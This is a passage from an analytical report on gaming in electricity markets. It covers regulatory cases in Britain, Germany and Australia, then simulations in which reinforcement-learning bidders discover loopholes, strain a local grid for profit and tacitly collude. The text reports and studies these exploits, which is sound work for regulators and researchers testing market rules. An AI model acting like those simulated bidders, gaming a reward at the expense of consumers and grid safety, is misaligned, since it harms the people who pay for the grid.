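A generator could use the same tactic without a false schedule if it was really willing to shut down. In the winters of 2021–22 and 2022–23, several plants withdrew their evening output at short notice and then asked for very high prices to stay on. On 24 November 2021, scarce supply and inflexible plants pushed the daily cost of the balancing mechanism to a record £62 million. Ofgem complained in its *Consultation on Inflexible Offers Licence Condition* (2023) that high prices lasted well beyond the hours of peak demand.

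The condition took effect in October 2023 and applies to any unit that must stay off for more than 60 minutes after stopping. If the owner cuts the unit's schedule to zero after the operational day begins at 5 a.m., the unit's offers must not bring an "excessive benefit". The owner can still withdraw the unit, and Ofgem doesn't have to prove that the schedule was false.

Ofgem (2025) measured the condition's effect on winter days when the forecast supply margin fell below 5 gigawatts. The condition covers units that withdrew during the day but not units whose owners had decided the day before not to run, and Ofgem compared the two groups.

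| | Winter 2022–23 | Winter 2023–24 | Winter 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days with a tight margin | 51 | 23 | 30 |
| Withdrawals during the day | 22 | 9 | 13 |
| Spending on those units | £23 million | under £3 million | under £3 million |
| Average margin over fuel and carbon costs, per megawatt-hour | £421 | £75 | £82 |
| Units left idle from the day before | 147 | 69 | 126 |
| Spending on those units | £87 million | £14 million | £36 million |

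Owners withdrew units about as often per tight day as before, but at much lower prices. Ofgem estimates that consumers would have paid £17 million more over the two later winters if the margin had stayed at £421. In that estimate, Ofgem attributes the whole fall in the margin to the condition, although 2022–23 was an unusually expensive winter.

The condition's effect can be roughly checked against spending on units it did not cover. Spending on them per tight day fell by 64 percent in the first winter and was 30 percent below its original level in the second. For covered units, the falls were at least 71 and 78 percent. The difference is small in the first winter and large in the second, which suggests that the condition worked but that calmer markets account for some of the saving. The comparison could exaggerate the effect, because owners may have moved plants into the uncovered group.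 The number of idle units per tight day rose from 2.9 to 4.2 between the first and last of these winters, but Ofgem considered its evidence of such a shift inconclusive.

On 8 January 2025, two gas plants received very high prices without breaching the condition. Before 5 a.m., their owners had told NESO that the plants would run in the morning and stop at about 1 p.m. NESO paid between £2,900 and £5,750 per megawatt-hour to keep them running into the evening. A third plant interrupted a planned outage and ran for £600 per megawatt-hour. NESO spent £20 million that day, compared with a daily average of £4.6 million in 2024, and slightly over £19 million of it went to these three plants.

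Supply was short because technical faults had cut off 2.9 gigawatts of import capacity and wind output was about 2 gigawatts below forecast. Ofgem accepts that occasional high prices in such conditions can attract supply and investment. But it called some of these prices "extremely high" and pointed out that NESO had few alternatives even with a day's notice.

Before the condition, an owner could lock in a profit at auction, watch how tight supply was becoming for the evening, and then decide whether to withdraw. Deciding a day ahead is riskier. On 22 January many plants tried the same approach, supply improved during the day, and they earned much less than plants that had sold their output in the day-ahead auctions.

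In 2023 Ofgem considered covering decisions made the day before. It chose not to, partly because owners might then hesitate to bring plants back early from an outage. The third plant came back early from an outage on 8 January. Ofgem said in November 2025 that it would consider further intervention if high prices persisted.

### Excessive prices for producing less

Much of Britain's wind power is in Scotland, and the lines to the south often can't carry all of it. NESO then pays generators behind the bottleneck to produce less. NESO may have only a few generators to choose from, so a separate rule, the Transmission Constraint Licence Condition, prohibits them from gaining an excessive benefit. The rule targets market power, and a generator can break it without submitting false data.

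A wind farm on a government contract for difference receives a guaranteed price for its output. When the market price is higher, it pays back the difference on what it generates. Suppose the guaranteed price is £150 per megawatt-hour, the market price is £200, and the farm has sold 100 megawatt-hours. If it generates, it keeps £15,000. If NESO tells it not to generate, it keeps the full £20,000, because NESO replaces the energy and the farm owes nothing back on energy it didn't generate. It could therefore pay NESO £50 per megawatt-hour and be no worse off than if it had generated. If it instead charges NESO £50 per megawatt-hour, it receives £25,000 in total.

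Beatrice, a 588-megawatt offshore wind farm, made a pricing error of this type. According to Ofgem, its prices did not properly reflect the payments it avoided by producing less. Beatrice accepted in 2024 that it had breached the condition, although it maintained that the breach was inadvertent. Ofgem listed five such cases since the start of 2023, worth £78.2 million in total:

| Generator | Type | Payment |
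|---|---|---|
| Drax Pumped Storage | Pumped storage | £6.12 million |
| SSE Generation | Generation company | £9.78 million |
| EP SHB | Gas | £23.63 million |
| Dorenell | Wind | £5.53 million |
| Beatrice | Offshore wind | £33.14 million |

EP SHB's breach lasted from October 2019 to May 2021, according to Ofgem's *Notice of penalty*. The operator needed the company's South Humber Bank plant to run at lower output because a fault might have suddenly disconnected it and put consumers' supply at risk.

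In April 2025 Ofgem published an update on another investigation, this one into the Moray East wind farm. Ofgem's *Investigation into Moray Offshore Windfarm (East) Limited's compliance with the TCLC* describes the farm's prices since September 2021 as apparently high relative to the expected cost of reducing its output. Opening the case did not imply any finding against the company.

Wind farms can also gain from the quantity they report. If a farm expects to produce 100 megawatt-hours but schedules 108, and NESO turns it down to zero, NESO pays it for eight megawatt-hours that it could not have produced. Bloomberg's *UK Wind Farm to Pay £33 Million for Breaching Market Rules* cites the agency's earlier investigation, which found that dozens of British wind farms had overstated their output and that Beatrice's forecasts were 6 to 10 percent too high between September 2021 and July 2022.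 Ofgem's published concerns about Beatrice were about its prices. Forecasts that stay too high for almost a year, when errors in that direction are profitable, need an explanation, although a single overstated forecast might be an honest mistake.

### Selling the same energy again and again

A battery behind a transmission bottleneck can sell energy, have NESO stop the delivery, and then sell the same energy again. Ofgem's *Repetitive Re-trading (RRT) by electricity storage in transmission constraint periods* (2026) traces the practice to Britain's single national wholesale price, which may be positive even where there is too much local generation.

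Suppose a battery's owner sells 25 megawatt-hours for one half-hour at £80 per megawatt-hour, earning £2,000. The lines are full, so NESO tells the owner not to discharge the battery. The owner pays NESO £75 for each undelivered megawatt-hour, or £1,875, and keeps the energy and £125. NESO buys the missing energy from a gas plant in the south at £110 per megawatt-hour, or £2,750, for a net cost of £875. The owner can then sell the same 25 megawatt-hours for a later half-hour. After six rounds, the owner has earned £750 and NESO has lost £5,250, without the battery having discharged at all.

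NESO estimates that this added about £99 million to balancing costs in 2025–26, up from £64 million the year before. The £64 million was equal to just under 4 percent of the £1.7 billion cost of managing overloaded lines that year. Pumped storage accounted for around 80 percent of the two-year total, but the monthly cost from batteries rose from £0.09 million in April 2024 to £3.9 million in March 2026.

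These figures are approximate. NESO counted a half-hour if it had turned a unit down within the previous 12 hours and the owner had then scheduled more output. Some owners may have raised their schedules for other reasons, and the method misses energy resold more than 12 hours later. Owners also have motives other than profit. Batteries with ancillary service contracts accounted for 77 percent of the batteries' share, and these must keep their state of charge within limits or face charges for non-delivery. A contract with NESO can therefore lead a battery to discharge into a bottleneck that NESO is trying to relieve.

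Ofgem does not regard reselling as a breach in itself. The schedule is truthful as long as the owner intends to discharge if NESO allows it. An owner who schedules output that the battery can't or won't deliver is probably manipulating the market. So is an owner who discharges when it would otherwise be unprofitable, to worsen a bottleneck and benefit from being turned down.

The second prohibition is especially relevant to bidding software. Ofgem says that pricing and dispatch decisions for batteries generally rely on algorithms, with varying involvement from traders, but does not say how many of the algorithms learn. It says firms should prevent them from moving output into periods when NESO is likely to turn the battery down. A reinforcement learning program could learn to move output this way if its reward included the gain from being turned down, because constrained half-hours would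 earn more. Its developers could test for this by retraining the program without that gain in its reward and checking whether the battery still sold in the same half-hours.

Tighter limits on bid prices would not remove the incentive. In the example, bidding £80 instead of £75 would eliminate the battery's profit from being turned down, but its owner would still have energy to sell at a positive wholesale price. NESO is reviewing how it dispatches storage behind bottlenecks. One longer-term possibility is to set schedules for extended periods that stay within the limits of the lines, instead of correcting them every half-hour.

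Storage owners cause only a small part of the wider problem. *Britain's zombie exports cost £36m in four days* (Watts, 2026) describes how NESO paid Scottish wind farms to switch off in late November 2026 while warning that the country might run short of power. Watts blames a shortage of transmission lines, so a record balancing bill is not by itself evidence of gaming.

### Germany's change of selection rule

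German grid operators pay reserve sellers a capacity price for each megawatt on standby and an energy price for each megawatt-hour used. Until October 2018 they selected sellers by capacity price alone, then called on them in order of energy price. A seller could get selected by bidding a capacity price near zero, ask for a very high energy price, and wait for the rare occasion when the operators needed almost all the reserves. In October 2017 such bids helped push the imbalance price above €20,000 per megawatt-hour for 15 minutes.

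The regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, responded with a selection rule that counted both prices. In outline,

score = capacity price + weight × energy price,

where the weight reflected how often operators expected to use the reserve, and the lowest scores won. Suppose one seller asks for €10 in capacity and €100 in energy, and another asks for nothing in capacity and €20,000 in energy. The old rule chose the second seller. With a weight of 0.05, the scores are 15 and 1,000, so the new rule chose the first.

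Reserve energy prices fell, which was the purpose of the change. But the imbalance price was based largely on what operators paid for that energy, so being out of balance also became cheaper. Suppose a supplier is 100 megawatt-hours short, the market price is €300 per megawatt-hour and it expects an imbalance price of €150. Buying the energy costs €30,000, while staying short costs €15,000. One supplier doing this causes little trouble, but operators size their reserves for accidental errors and can't cover many firms staying short at once.

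On 6, 12 and 25 June 2019 the German system was severely short of power. Operators needed more than their normal reserves and drew on help from neighbouring countries. Germany already linked its imbalance price to an average of intraday market prices, but that average included trades made hours earlier. When prices rose late in the day, the average lagged, and staying short could still be cheaper than buying power.

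The Bundesnetzagentur found that some firms had failed in their duty to keep their accounts balanced. It also fined two trading companies for market manipulation because they sold power they did not have. Such sales give buyers a false signal about supply, which goes beyond exploiting a low imbalance price. Both the selection rule and forecasting errors contributed to the shortages.

In July 2019 the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf overturned the selection rule, in a challenge that had begun before the June shortages. Operators returned to selection by capacity price, which restored the incentive to ask for extreme energy prices. In 2020 they tied the imbalance price to more recent intraday trades, which made it harder to save money by staying short. To deal with the extreme energy prices, they opened a separate market for balancing energy in November 2020, where sellers without a capacity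 contract could compete on the energy price.

### Hornsdale's missing response

The Hornsdale Power Reserve, a large battery in South Australia, sold services that AEMO buys in case a power station or major line fails. The battery was paid for being available even on days when no response was needed, and its meter could show a problem only when the frequency moved far enough to require a response.

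On 9 October 2019, the Kogan Creek power station in Queensland tripped. Hornsdale delivered less than it had offered, and AEMO looked into the shortfall. The Australian Energy Regulator later took Hornsdale's owner to court over offers made between July and November 2019. In June 2022 the Federal Court ordered the company to pay a A$900,000 penalty.

The cause appears to have been how the battery's controls were configured, and the court did not find that the company had planned to withhold the service. The rules required a seller to be able to deliver what it offered at all times, so the regulator did not need to prove intent. The case resembles NextEra's outdated controllers more than Terra-Gen's decision to leave the market.

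A learning program could make the same error without any sign of trouble in training. If its training records contained no major power station failure, an unresponsive battery would earn as much as a responsive one, and slightly more if responding caused wear. Australia's newer Frequency Performance Payments reward and charge units for everyday deviations, so they cannot replace tests of how a battery responds to a rare failure.

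### Whether rules or penalties ended the conduct

| Conduct | Payment exploited | False statement? | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterGen, 2016 | High offers to run through the afternoon | Yes | Not the penalty, which came more than three years later |
| Short-notice withdrawals in Britain | The same | Not necessarily | A licence condition cut the prices, but withdrawals continued |
| Reselling stored energy in Britain | Wholesale sales that NESO has to reverse | Not if the owner intends to deliver | It continues |
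| Short positions in Germany, June 2019 | An imbalance price below the market price | In some cases | The later price change weakened the incentive |
| Hornsdale, 2019 | Availability payments | The offers were wrong, but the court did not find a plan | Hornsdale's offers were deliverable again by late 2019, long before the penalty |

Penalties came too late to limit the original harm in the InterGen and Hornsdale cases, though they may have deterred other firms. Rule changes took effect faster but had side effects. Germany's selection rule lowered one price but made another too low, and Britain's licence condition left owners free to make the same decision a day earlier. A program retrained after such a change would search for profitable strategies under the new rules just as it did under the old ones.

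## Simulations in which a learning bidder searches for loopholes

Grid operators have usually found loopholes after sellers had begun to profit from them, but they can also search for them in advance. An operator writes the proposed rules into software, lets a learning program bid in the simulated market, and uses the program's simulated profit as its reward. If the program earns more than expected, the operator can examine its bids to find out why.

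A learning bidder can earn a high profit without exploiting a flaw, for example by charging a battery at noon and selling in the evening. Researchers therefore compare the result with a benchmark, such as the outcome when plants offer at cost, and check the effect on the grid. In a 2021 study of a local market for voltage support, Wolgast and colleagues called a strategy an economic attack only if it raised the bidder's expected profit, damaged the health of the grid and worked repeatedly. These criteria are close to the definition of gaming used here.

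A successful search shows that a program can find, without instruction, a series of permitted actions that leads to a loophole. It does not show that real firms would use the loophole. Firms risk fines and damage to their reputation, rarely have the operator's model of the grid, and pay for their own failed experiments, as JP Morgan did in the Midwest, while a simulated bidder can fail thousands of times at almost no cost. An unsuccessful search is weaker evidence, because the program may have missed a strategy that a trader would notice.

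Searching for loopholes has become much faster. *PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulates five kinds of power market entirely on graphics processors. It can run 1,024 copies of a 1,200-participant market at once, completing more than 27,000 market steps per second.

### A cap on markups in California

Yu, Liu and Price (2010), in *Evaluation of Market Rules Using a Multi-Agent System Method*, tested a rule against market power that California was planning to adopt, modeled on PJM's. Under this rule, the operator clears the market twice. The first run ignores bottlenecks where too few sellers compete, and the second includes every line limit. A plant that produces more in the second run is needed because of a bottleneck, so it may have market power. The operator therefore caps its offer at 10 percent above its estimated cost. For example, a $58 offer from a plant that costs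 $50 per megawatt-hour to run would be lowered to $55.

The simulation used a simplified western grid with 225 connection points and hourly data from May to October 2004. Each of 23 thermal plants had its own Q-learning program. Every day, each program received the forecast demand and the price from a recent day with similar demand. It then chose a markup of up to 16 percent on energy and a price for upward regulation and spinning reserve.

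Buyers paid an average of 9.7 percent more without the rule than if every plant had offered at cost, and 2 percent more with it. The largest plant's profit was 47.9 percent above the benchmark without the rule, but the plant gained nothing from strategic bidding when the rule applied. The programs were exploiting market power, with some tacit collusion between large plants, rather than a loophole in a payment formula.

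The same algorithm settled on lower markups when the plant belonged to a company that bought more electricity than it generated, because high prices cost that company money. The reward in such a simulation has to represent the whole firm's interests, or the program may exploit a market in ways its real owner would not want.

The study shows that the rule worked against markups, but the programs could try little else. Their markups, which ranged from 0 to 16 percent, could not have produced the extreme price combinations that JP Morgan's traders began to use in September of the same year, and the programs could not change a plant's minimum run time. More training would therefore not have led them to the strategies that cost California the most.

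### Straining a local grid to sell voltage support

Wolgast and colleagues let their program control electricity use instead of bids. They simulated a rural grid whose operator bought reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing work. Generators can supply or absorb reactive power to control the voltage, but they have to be close to where it is needed.

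The program controlled nine flexible loads. Its reward was the profit of nine generators in the same part of the grid, minus a penalty for impossible instructions. The loads made up about 12 percent of the grid's load capacity, and the generators 4 percent of its generating capacity. The generators' offers were fixed, so the program could not increase its reward by raising their prices.

The program learned to increase consumption until the local grid approached its limits. The operator's software then had to buy reactive power nearby, often from the program's own generators. The owner creates this kind of market power by causing the problem. Wolgast and colleagues trained 15 copies from different random starting points, and all of them found some version of the strategy. Profit was on average 323 percent higher than when loads followed their normal pattern. Over 12 weeks of data not used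 in training, line overloads rose from 3 to an average of about 2,200, and cases of low voltage from none to about 3,100.

The operator's software was vulnerable because it treated the grid's limits as absolute and accepted any price to stay within them. Wolgast and colleagues suggested that a less heavily loaded grid and softer limits could remove the vulnerability.

The researchers had also made the strategy easier to find by tripling all the loads in the grid, which they acknowledged was unrealistic, and by assuming that the operator had no voltage equipment of its own. The study is therefore good evidence that the mechanism can work, but not of how much a real owner would earn. It also shows the danger of relying on one algorithm, because a second one gained nothing over the benchmark when the researchers repeated the experiment.

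### Entering only the later auction

In Europe, sellers of reserves often had to set their prices for capacity and balancing energy at the same time, well before delivery. An EU regulation adopted in 2017 called for a separate energy auction close to delivery, in which all successful sellers would receive the same price. Researchers in Delft and Vienna used learning bidders to test this reform.

In a model based on Austrian data, Poplavskaya, Lago and de Vries (2020), in *Effect of market design on strategic bidding behavior*, gave each of three firms four generators. A learning program could ask for between one and ten times each generator's cost. The average prices for upward balancing energy, in euros per megawatt-hour, were as follows:

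| | Each seller receives its own offer | All receive the highest accepted offer |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity and energy prices submitted together | 294 | 269 |
| Separate energy auction | 269 | 178 |

When all three firms offered at cost, the average price was €39. The reform reduced prices, but even under the best design they were more than four times that level. More competitors helped only somewhat. Six learning firms still averaged €225 in a separate auction that paid each seller its own offer. When one firm learned and five offered at cost, the average was between €92 and €108, depending on the design.

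The ranking of the designs is more reliable than the prices, which depend partly on how high the researchers let the programs bid. Some prices spiked to nine times the cost of the most expensive generator, close to the limit of ten times. A higher limit might have produced higher spikes.

The reform also lets firms sell balancing energy without a capacity contract. Some of these firms have lost the capacity auction, and others never entered it. Poplavskaya, Lago and colleagues (2021), in *Making the most of short-term flexibility in the balancing market*, studied their effect on a firm with two learning programs, one for each auction. Both programs received a reward based on the firm's combined profit, and two rival firms offered at cost. The operator's annual costs, in millions of euros, were:

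| | Capacity | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three firms offer at cost | 12.6 | 6.0 | 18.6 |
| One firm learns | 19.0 | 18.9 | 37.9 |
| One firm learns, and an outside firm joins the energy auction | 19.3 | 2.2 | 21.5 |
| The same, and losers of the capacity auction can join too | 22.1 | 0.5 | 22.6 |

The outside firm removed most of the extra cost. Admitting the losers of the capacity auction saved another €1.7 million on energy but added €2.8 million to the cost of capacity, leaving the operator slightly worse off. This change would have looked like an improvement in a study of the energy auction alone.

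Before any newcomers could enter, the learning firm offered upward capacity below cost 16 percent of the time. It accepted a loss to gain entry to the energy auction, where its profit from upward balancing was about five times as high. Once it could sell energy without winning a capacity contract, it offered upward capacity below cost only 3 percent of the time. This drop makes the explanation for the below-cost offers more convincing than the profit figures alone would. The simulated firm had found a version of the tactic that German sellers used until 2018.

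Germany's experience also shows that results depend heavily on new sellers entering the market. When Germany opened its separate energy auction in November 2020, few new sellers were probably ready to enter. According to Poplavskaya and colleagues, prices reached tens of thousands of euros per megawatt-hour before the regulator capped them at €10,000. But the German auction still paid each seller its own offer price, so it was not an exact test of the simulated design.

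### Increase-decrease gaming

Most European wholesale markets, like Britain's, set one price for a large zone, and the operator then has to correct trades that would overload a line. *Market-Based Redispatch in Zonal Electricity Markets*, by Hirth and Schlecht, describes this correction as redispatch, in which the operator has a plant beyond the bottleneck produce more and a plant before it produce less. Many countries have required generators to take part and compensated them for their costs. If generators can instead name their own prices, they may profit by making the bottleneck worse in the wholesale market and then offering to relieve it in the redispatch market, a strategy called increase-decrease gaming.

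An example zone has a windy north and a south that consumes 1,500 megawatts. The line between them can carry 1,000 megawatts. Northern wind farms produce 1,000 megawatts at no cost, and southern gas plants can produce another 1,000 at €50 per megawatt-hour. A 300-megawatt gas plant in the north costs €60 per megawatt-hour to run.

If everyone offers at cost, the wind farms and southern plants supply all the power. The price is €50, the line is exactly full, and the northern gas plant stays off. If the northern plant instead offers its 300 megawatts at €40, it displaces southern plants in the day-ahead market, where the price is still €50. The line would then have to carry 1,300 megawatts, 300 more than its capacity, so the operator needs 300 megawatts less from the north and 300 more from the south.

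The northern plant offers to pay the operator €20 for each megawatt-hour it doesn't have to produce. The wind farms would pay nothing, since they save no fuel by stopping, so the operator accepts the gas plant's offer. For one hour, the payments are:

| | Northern gas plant | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead sale of 300 MWh at €50 | +€15,000 | – |
| Payment for not producing, at €20 | −€6,000 | +€6,000 |
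| Replacement power from the south, at €50 | – | −€15,000 |
| Result | +€9,000 | −€9,000 |

Every plant produces as much as it would have without the game, but the northern plant has gained €9,000 at the operator's expense. A southern plant can play the opposite game by staying out of the day-ahead market and then asking the operator for a higher price.

The strategy is risky when the bottleneck is uncertain. If the wind farms produce only 700 megawatts, the line can carry the gas plant's output too. The plant then has to run at a cost of €60 and sell at €50, so it loses €3,000. With these numbers, the plant profits on average only if the line is full more than a quarter of the time.

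A learning program can miss the strategy even when the bottleneck is predictable. Suppose the wind farms always produce 800 megawatts, which leaves 200 megawatts of room on the line:

| Gas plant's day-ahead sale | Output after redispatch | Profit for the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | 0 MW | €0 |
| 100 MW | 100 MW | −€1,000 |
| 200 MW | 200 MW | −€2,000 |
| 300 MW | 200 MW | +€1,000 |

A program that starts at zero and increases its sales in small steps will lose more with each increase. It may return to zero without trying 300 megawatts, the only profitable choice.

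In *Model design for the analysis of market-based redispatch*, Zobernig, Tolstrup and colleagues trained gas and wind plants with a deep learning algorithm in a day-ahead market followed by a redispatch market. The algorithm did not always find the best strategy, and the plants it trained sometimes earned less than plants that offered at cost. To make the search easier, they then trained each plant's decisions in the two markets separately, while still rewarding it for its combined profit. Pan and colleagues report that independent learners in their simulations could also miss strategies that lay beyond a region of lower profit.

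*Mitigating Increase-Decrease Gaming with Alternative Connection Agreements* (van der Holst, Swarts and colleagues, 2025) reports that simulated learning bidders in two earlier studies also adopted increase-decrease gaming as their best strategy, without information about their rivals' costs or grids. Economists often assume that a bidder has this information when they calculate such strategies, but these simulations show that ignorance of the grid does not reliably prevent the gaming.

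Van der Holst and colleagues calculated the strategies in their study by optimisation, without a learning program. They studied a Dutch-style contract that lets a local operator restrict a customer's connection for up to 15 percent of the hours in a year. Applying it to a fleet of electric vehicles that gamed its charging schedule could reduce redispatch costs substantially, by 25 percent in one example. Both sides in the model knew each other's aims and limits, so the researchers treat the results as upper bounds. *The inc-dec game and how to mitigate it* (2024) also considers local network tariffs and separate prices for different points on the grid. In the two-zone example, separate prices would remove the gain, because the wind farms could fill the line for less than the gas plant's €40 offer.

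Some studies report a similar pattern of profits without examining whether it is gaming. Zhang, Montazeri and colleagues (2025), in *Arbitrage Tactics in Local Markets via Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated firms that manage groups of households. One program traded in a local day-ahead market, and a second sold flexibility to the grid operator afterwards. When the two programs coordinated, the firms had higher costs in the first market but did better in the later ones, and their profits rose by an average of 40.6 percent. The increase alone doesn't show whether the firms found cheaper ways to help the grid or created a need for flexibility that the operator then paid them to meet. A test for gaming would also compare how much flexibility the operator had to buy with and without coordination.

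### Batteries paid by performance score

PJM's regulation formulas would be a natural subject for such a test, but the recent ancillary service simulations described here were not designed to look for gaming. The program controlling the Belgian battery learned to trade around its reserve commitments. Pan and colleagues built an ancillary market that pays generators for energy and reserved capacity, without a performance score. The programs in both simulations maximise profit.

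Levy, Segev and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Modeling, Simulating, and Optimizing Energy Markets*, trained one program to act as a storage owner and maximise its trading revenue, and another to act as a grid operator and reduce costs and imbalances. They came closer to what a test for gaming would need because they judged the outcome by the energy drawn from each source, including emergency reserves, instead of by the programs' rewards. An operator that learned its production schedule used more reserves than one with a fixed schedule, even before any storage was added. A similar independent measure could reveal a battery whose revenue rises while its contribution to the grid falls.

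PJM's old score offers a test with a known answer, because a battery could move too little and lose points only on precision. If it responded at once but moved only a fraction *f* as far as PJM asked, its score was

score = (1 + 1 + f) ÷ 3.

At the prices in the earlier example, a 10 megawatt battery on the fast signal would earn $165 an hour for a perfect response. If it moved 1 percent as far, it would score 0.67 and earn about $111. If a full response causes $80 of wear an hour, and wear is proportional to movement, the battery nets $85 an hour by responding fully and almost $110 by hardly moving. A capable learning program should find the second strategy. If precision were the only component of the score, hardly moving would earn almost nothing at the same prices, so the program should return to a full response.

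The result would need checking before anyone concluded that PJM had been paying batteries to barely move. Small errors in real meters and equipment could easily hide such tiny movements and ruin the accuracy score. A simulator that left out these errors, or left out PJM's use of past scores to choose resources, would make the loophole look larger than it was.

### Loopholes that exist only in the simulator

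A program learns from the rules its developers have coded, including their simplifications and mistakes, so an exploit it finds may be impossible in the real market. In another part of the 2021 Delft study, all three original firms learned. The operator's annual capacity costs reached €541.5 million when outside firms and losing bidders could both join the energy auction, compared with €12.6 million when everyone offered at cost.

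Much of this increase came from the price assumed for a backup seller. Poplavskaya and colleagues added this seller because the learning firms could withhold capacity, and it always asked for €300 per megawatt. In one version, the average price of upward capacity was €294. The researchers warned readers to treat these results with caution. The firms may well have learned to withhold capacity, but the model can't be used to estimate what that would cost a real operator. Rerunning it with backup prices of €200 and €400 would show how much of the total depended on the assumed price.

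The same approach would work for the tripled loads in the voltage study. If the strategy disappears at normal load, the result is a warning about heavily strained grids. If it persists at normal load, and also when the operator has some voltage equipment of its own, the case for changing the rules is much stronger.

Errors in the market software are harder to notice because the learning program may exploit them. Pan and colleagues simplified the day-ahead decision about which plants to start. Their software first allows plants to be partly on, then rounds the answer and recalculates production. A learning program could learn to profit from the rounding, even if the real market had no such weakness. The researchers compared the outcomes with exact solutions from an independent program and checked their prices and payments separately. Agreement on ordinary bids isn't quite enough, since a learning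 program may make very unusual ones. The bids that earned the extra profit should also go through the independent program.

Economic theory can help show whether the learning works. Before testing the European reform, Poplavskaya and colleagues put two sellers in a market that either could supply alone. When both had the same costs, they learned to offer at cost, as theory predicts. When one had costs of €40 and its rival offered at €50, the cheaper seller settled on €48.30, just low enough to win. In *Nonconvex Game and Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning for Zonal Ancillary Markets*, Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues (2025) compared learning bidders with two exact methods on German and Austrian data. The learners produced lower market costs but spread profits less consistently between firms. The lower costs could mean that the learners missed profitable bids.

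These comparisons become harder when several programs learn at once, because each one changes the market for the others. *Non-stationarity in multiagent reinforcement learning in electricity market simulation* (Renshaw-Whitman, Zobernig and colleagues, 2024) is about this problem. A strategy that appears in one run may be a response to a rival's temporary mistake, so researchers need to repeat the training and then test the finished strategy against rivals that have also had time to adapt.

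Past enforcement cases could provide the most direct check on a simulator's market rules. Given JP Morgan's bids for 22 September 2010 and that day's prices and operating data, a simulator of the old Californian market should produce roughly the make-whole payment in FERC's accounts. If it doesn't, the simulator lacks the loophole, and a program trained in it can't find it. Once the simulator passes this check, researchers can remove JP Morgan's bids and see whether a learning program discovers them without help. If the program fails to do so, its failure to find a loophole in a new rule is only weak evidence that the rule is sound.

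## Simulations of tacit collusion between learning bidders

Unlike exploiting a flaw in a payment rule, which a single program can do, tacit collusion needs at least two sellers. When several programs learn in the same market, they sometimes settle on prices far above cost although nobody told them to cooperate. Researchers disagree about how often this is collusion, since the programs may instead be using market power or may have failed to learn that a lower offer would earn more. Nearly all of these simulations model energy auctions or sales of consumer goods. Very few model balancing energy, and none described here models regulation, so the results apply to those services only by analogy.

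### Why a high price does not prove collusion

Suppose two power plants can each produce 100 megawatts at a cost of €20 per megawatt-hour. All sellers receive the price of the highest accepted offer, and no offer can exceed €100. The competitive benchmark is €20, the price when both plants offer at cost.

In one hour, consumers need 150 megawatts. One plant offers at €20 and the other at €100, and the operator needs both, so the price is €100. The plant with the low offer earns €8,000 and the other earns €4,000. The second plant can't gain by offering less. If it lowered its offer but stayed above €20, it would still sell 50 megawatt-hours, at a lower price. If it went below €20, it would sell more but make no profit. This is a one-shot Nash equilibrium, because neither seller can earn more in that hour by changing only its own offer. The price is five times the benchmark, entirely because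 of market power.

In another hour, consumers need only 90 megawatts, which either plant could supply alone. Both offer at €100, split the sales and earn €3,600 each. A plant that cut its offer to €99 would sell all 90 megawatt-hours and earn €7,110, so both offering at €100 is not a one-shot equilibrium. The plant has a reason to keep its offer high only if it would later lose more from a cut than it gained. If its rival responded by offering at €20 for two hours, the plant would gain €3,510 and then lose €7,200. Economists call this response punishment, and generally speak of collusion only when punishment, or the prospect of it, keeps prices high.

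Two programs could also both offer €100 because neither has tried €99 often enough to learn what it earns. The price alone does not distinguish these explanations:

| Why the price is €100 | Would a lower offer earn more at once? | Would the rival's response make it unprofitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | No | There is no gain to cancel |
| Tacit collusion | Yes | Yes |
| Failure to learn | Yes | No |

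In a simulation, researchers can force one bidding program to lower its offer and watch how the others respond. They can't do this to firms in a live market, where they have to rely on statistical screens of past bids.

Punishment requires memory, because a program that doesn't record past prices can't respond to a cut. It also requires foresight, which researchers set through the discount factor, the weight a program gives to profit one round later. In the example, the price cut is unprofitable at a discount factor of 0.95, because the two lost hours count as €6,669, but profitable at 0.5, because they count as €2,700.

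### From pricing programs to electricity generators

Tellidou and Bakirtzis studied tacit collusion between learning electricity generators in 2007. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak reported that Q-learning firms produced less than in the one-shot equilibrium, which raised prices, and called this collusion. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that the effect was even larger for firms without memory, which had no means of colluding, and for firms without foresight, which had no reason to.

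Calvano and colleagues simulated two sellers of similar products, each using Q-learning to choose among 15 prices. The programs remembered one round and had a discount factor of 0.95. The researchers ran 1,000 separate sessions for each setting and measured the result as

profit gain = (average profit − one-shot equilibrium profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − one-shot equilibrium profit).

In the main experiment the gain was 85 percent, which put profits about 44 percent above the one-shot equilibrium. The researchers then forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. On average the other seller cut its price too, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases and typically reduced the deviating seller's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent.

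After a small forced price cut, both sellers priced even lower in the next round. Had they been drifting back to their usual prices, they would have raised them, so this is good evidence of punishment. The profit gain also shrank when the sellers gave less weight to future profits, as theory predicts. At a discount factor of 0.35 it fell to 16 percent, and the coarse list of prices could explain most of what remained.

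*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) compared Q-learning programs with people in the same kind of market. Markets with only programs could be more collusive than markets with only people, especially inexperienced people. When people and programs competed with each other, the results varied widely because people used many different strategies.

In a 2020 study of electricity markets, Liang and colleagues varied the discount factor of generators that used a deep learning algorithm. A higher discount factor raised the generators' profits and moved the market away from the calculated equilibrium, according to the literature review in *Assessing long-term electricity market design for ambitious decarbonization targets* (Gonzalez-Ruiz, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues, 2026). One would expect this from collusion, but profits alone don't show whether the generators punished price cuts.

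Esmaeili Aliabadi and Chan used a stricter standard in 2022, calling an outcome collusive only if every generator earned more than in any one-shot equilibrium. Ordinary market power alone cannot explain such an outcome, but programs that fail to learn can also produce one. To apply the standard, researchers have to calculate every equilibrium, which is practical only in a very simple market.

### Four generators on a small grid

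In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (August 2026), Seredyński and Tsaousoglou used behavioural tests instead. They adapted the grid from Esmaeili Aliabadi and Chan, whose compact market allowed strong collusion to arise. The grid has seven connection points and four generators with a combined capacity of 157 megawatts.

The researchers varied three things:

| Feature | Settings |
|---|---|
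| Transmission lines | With limits or without |
| Total demand | 66, 85 or 96 megawatts |
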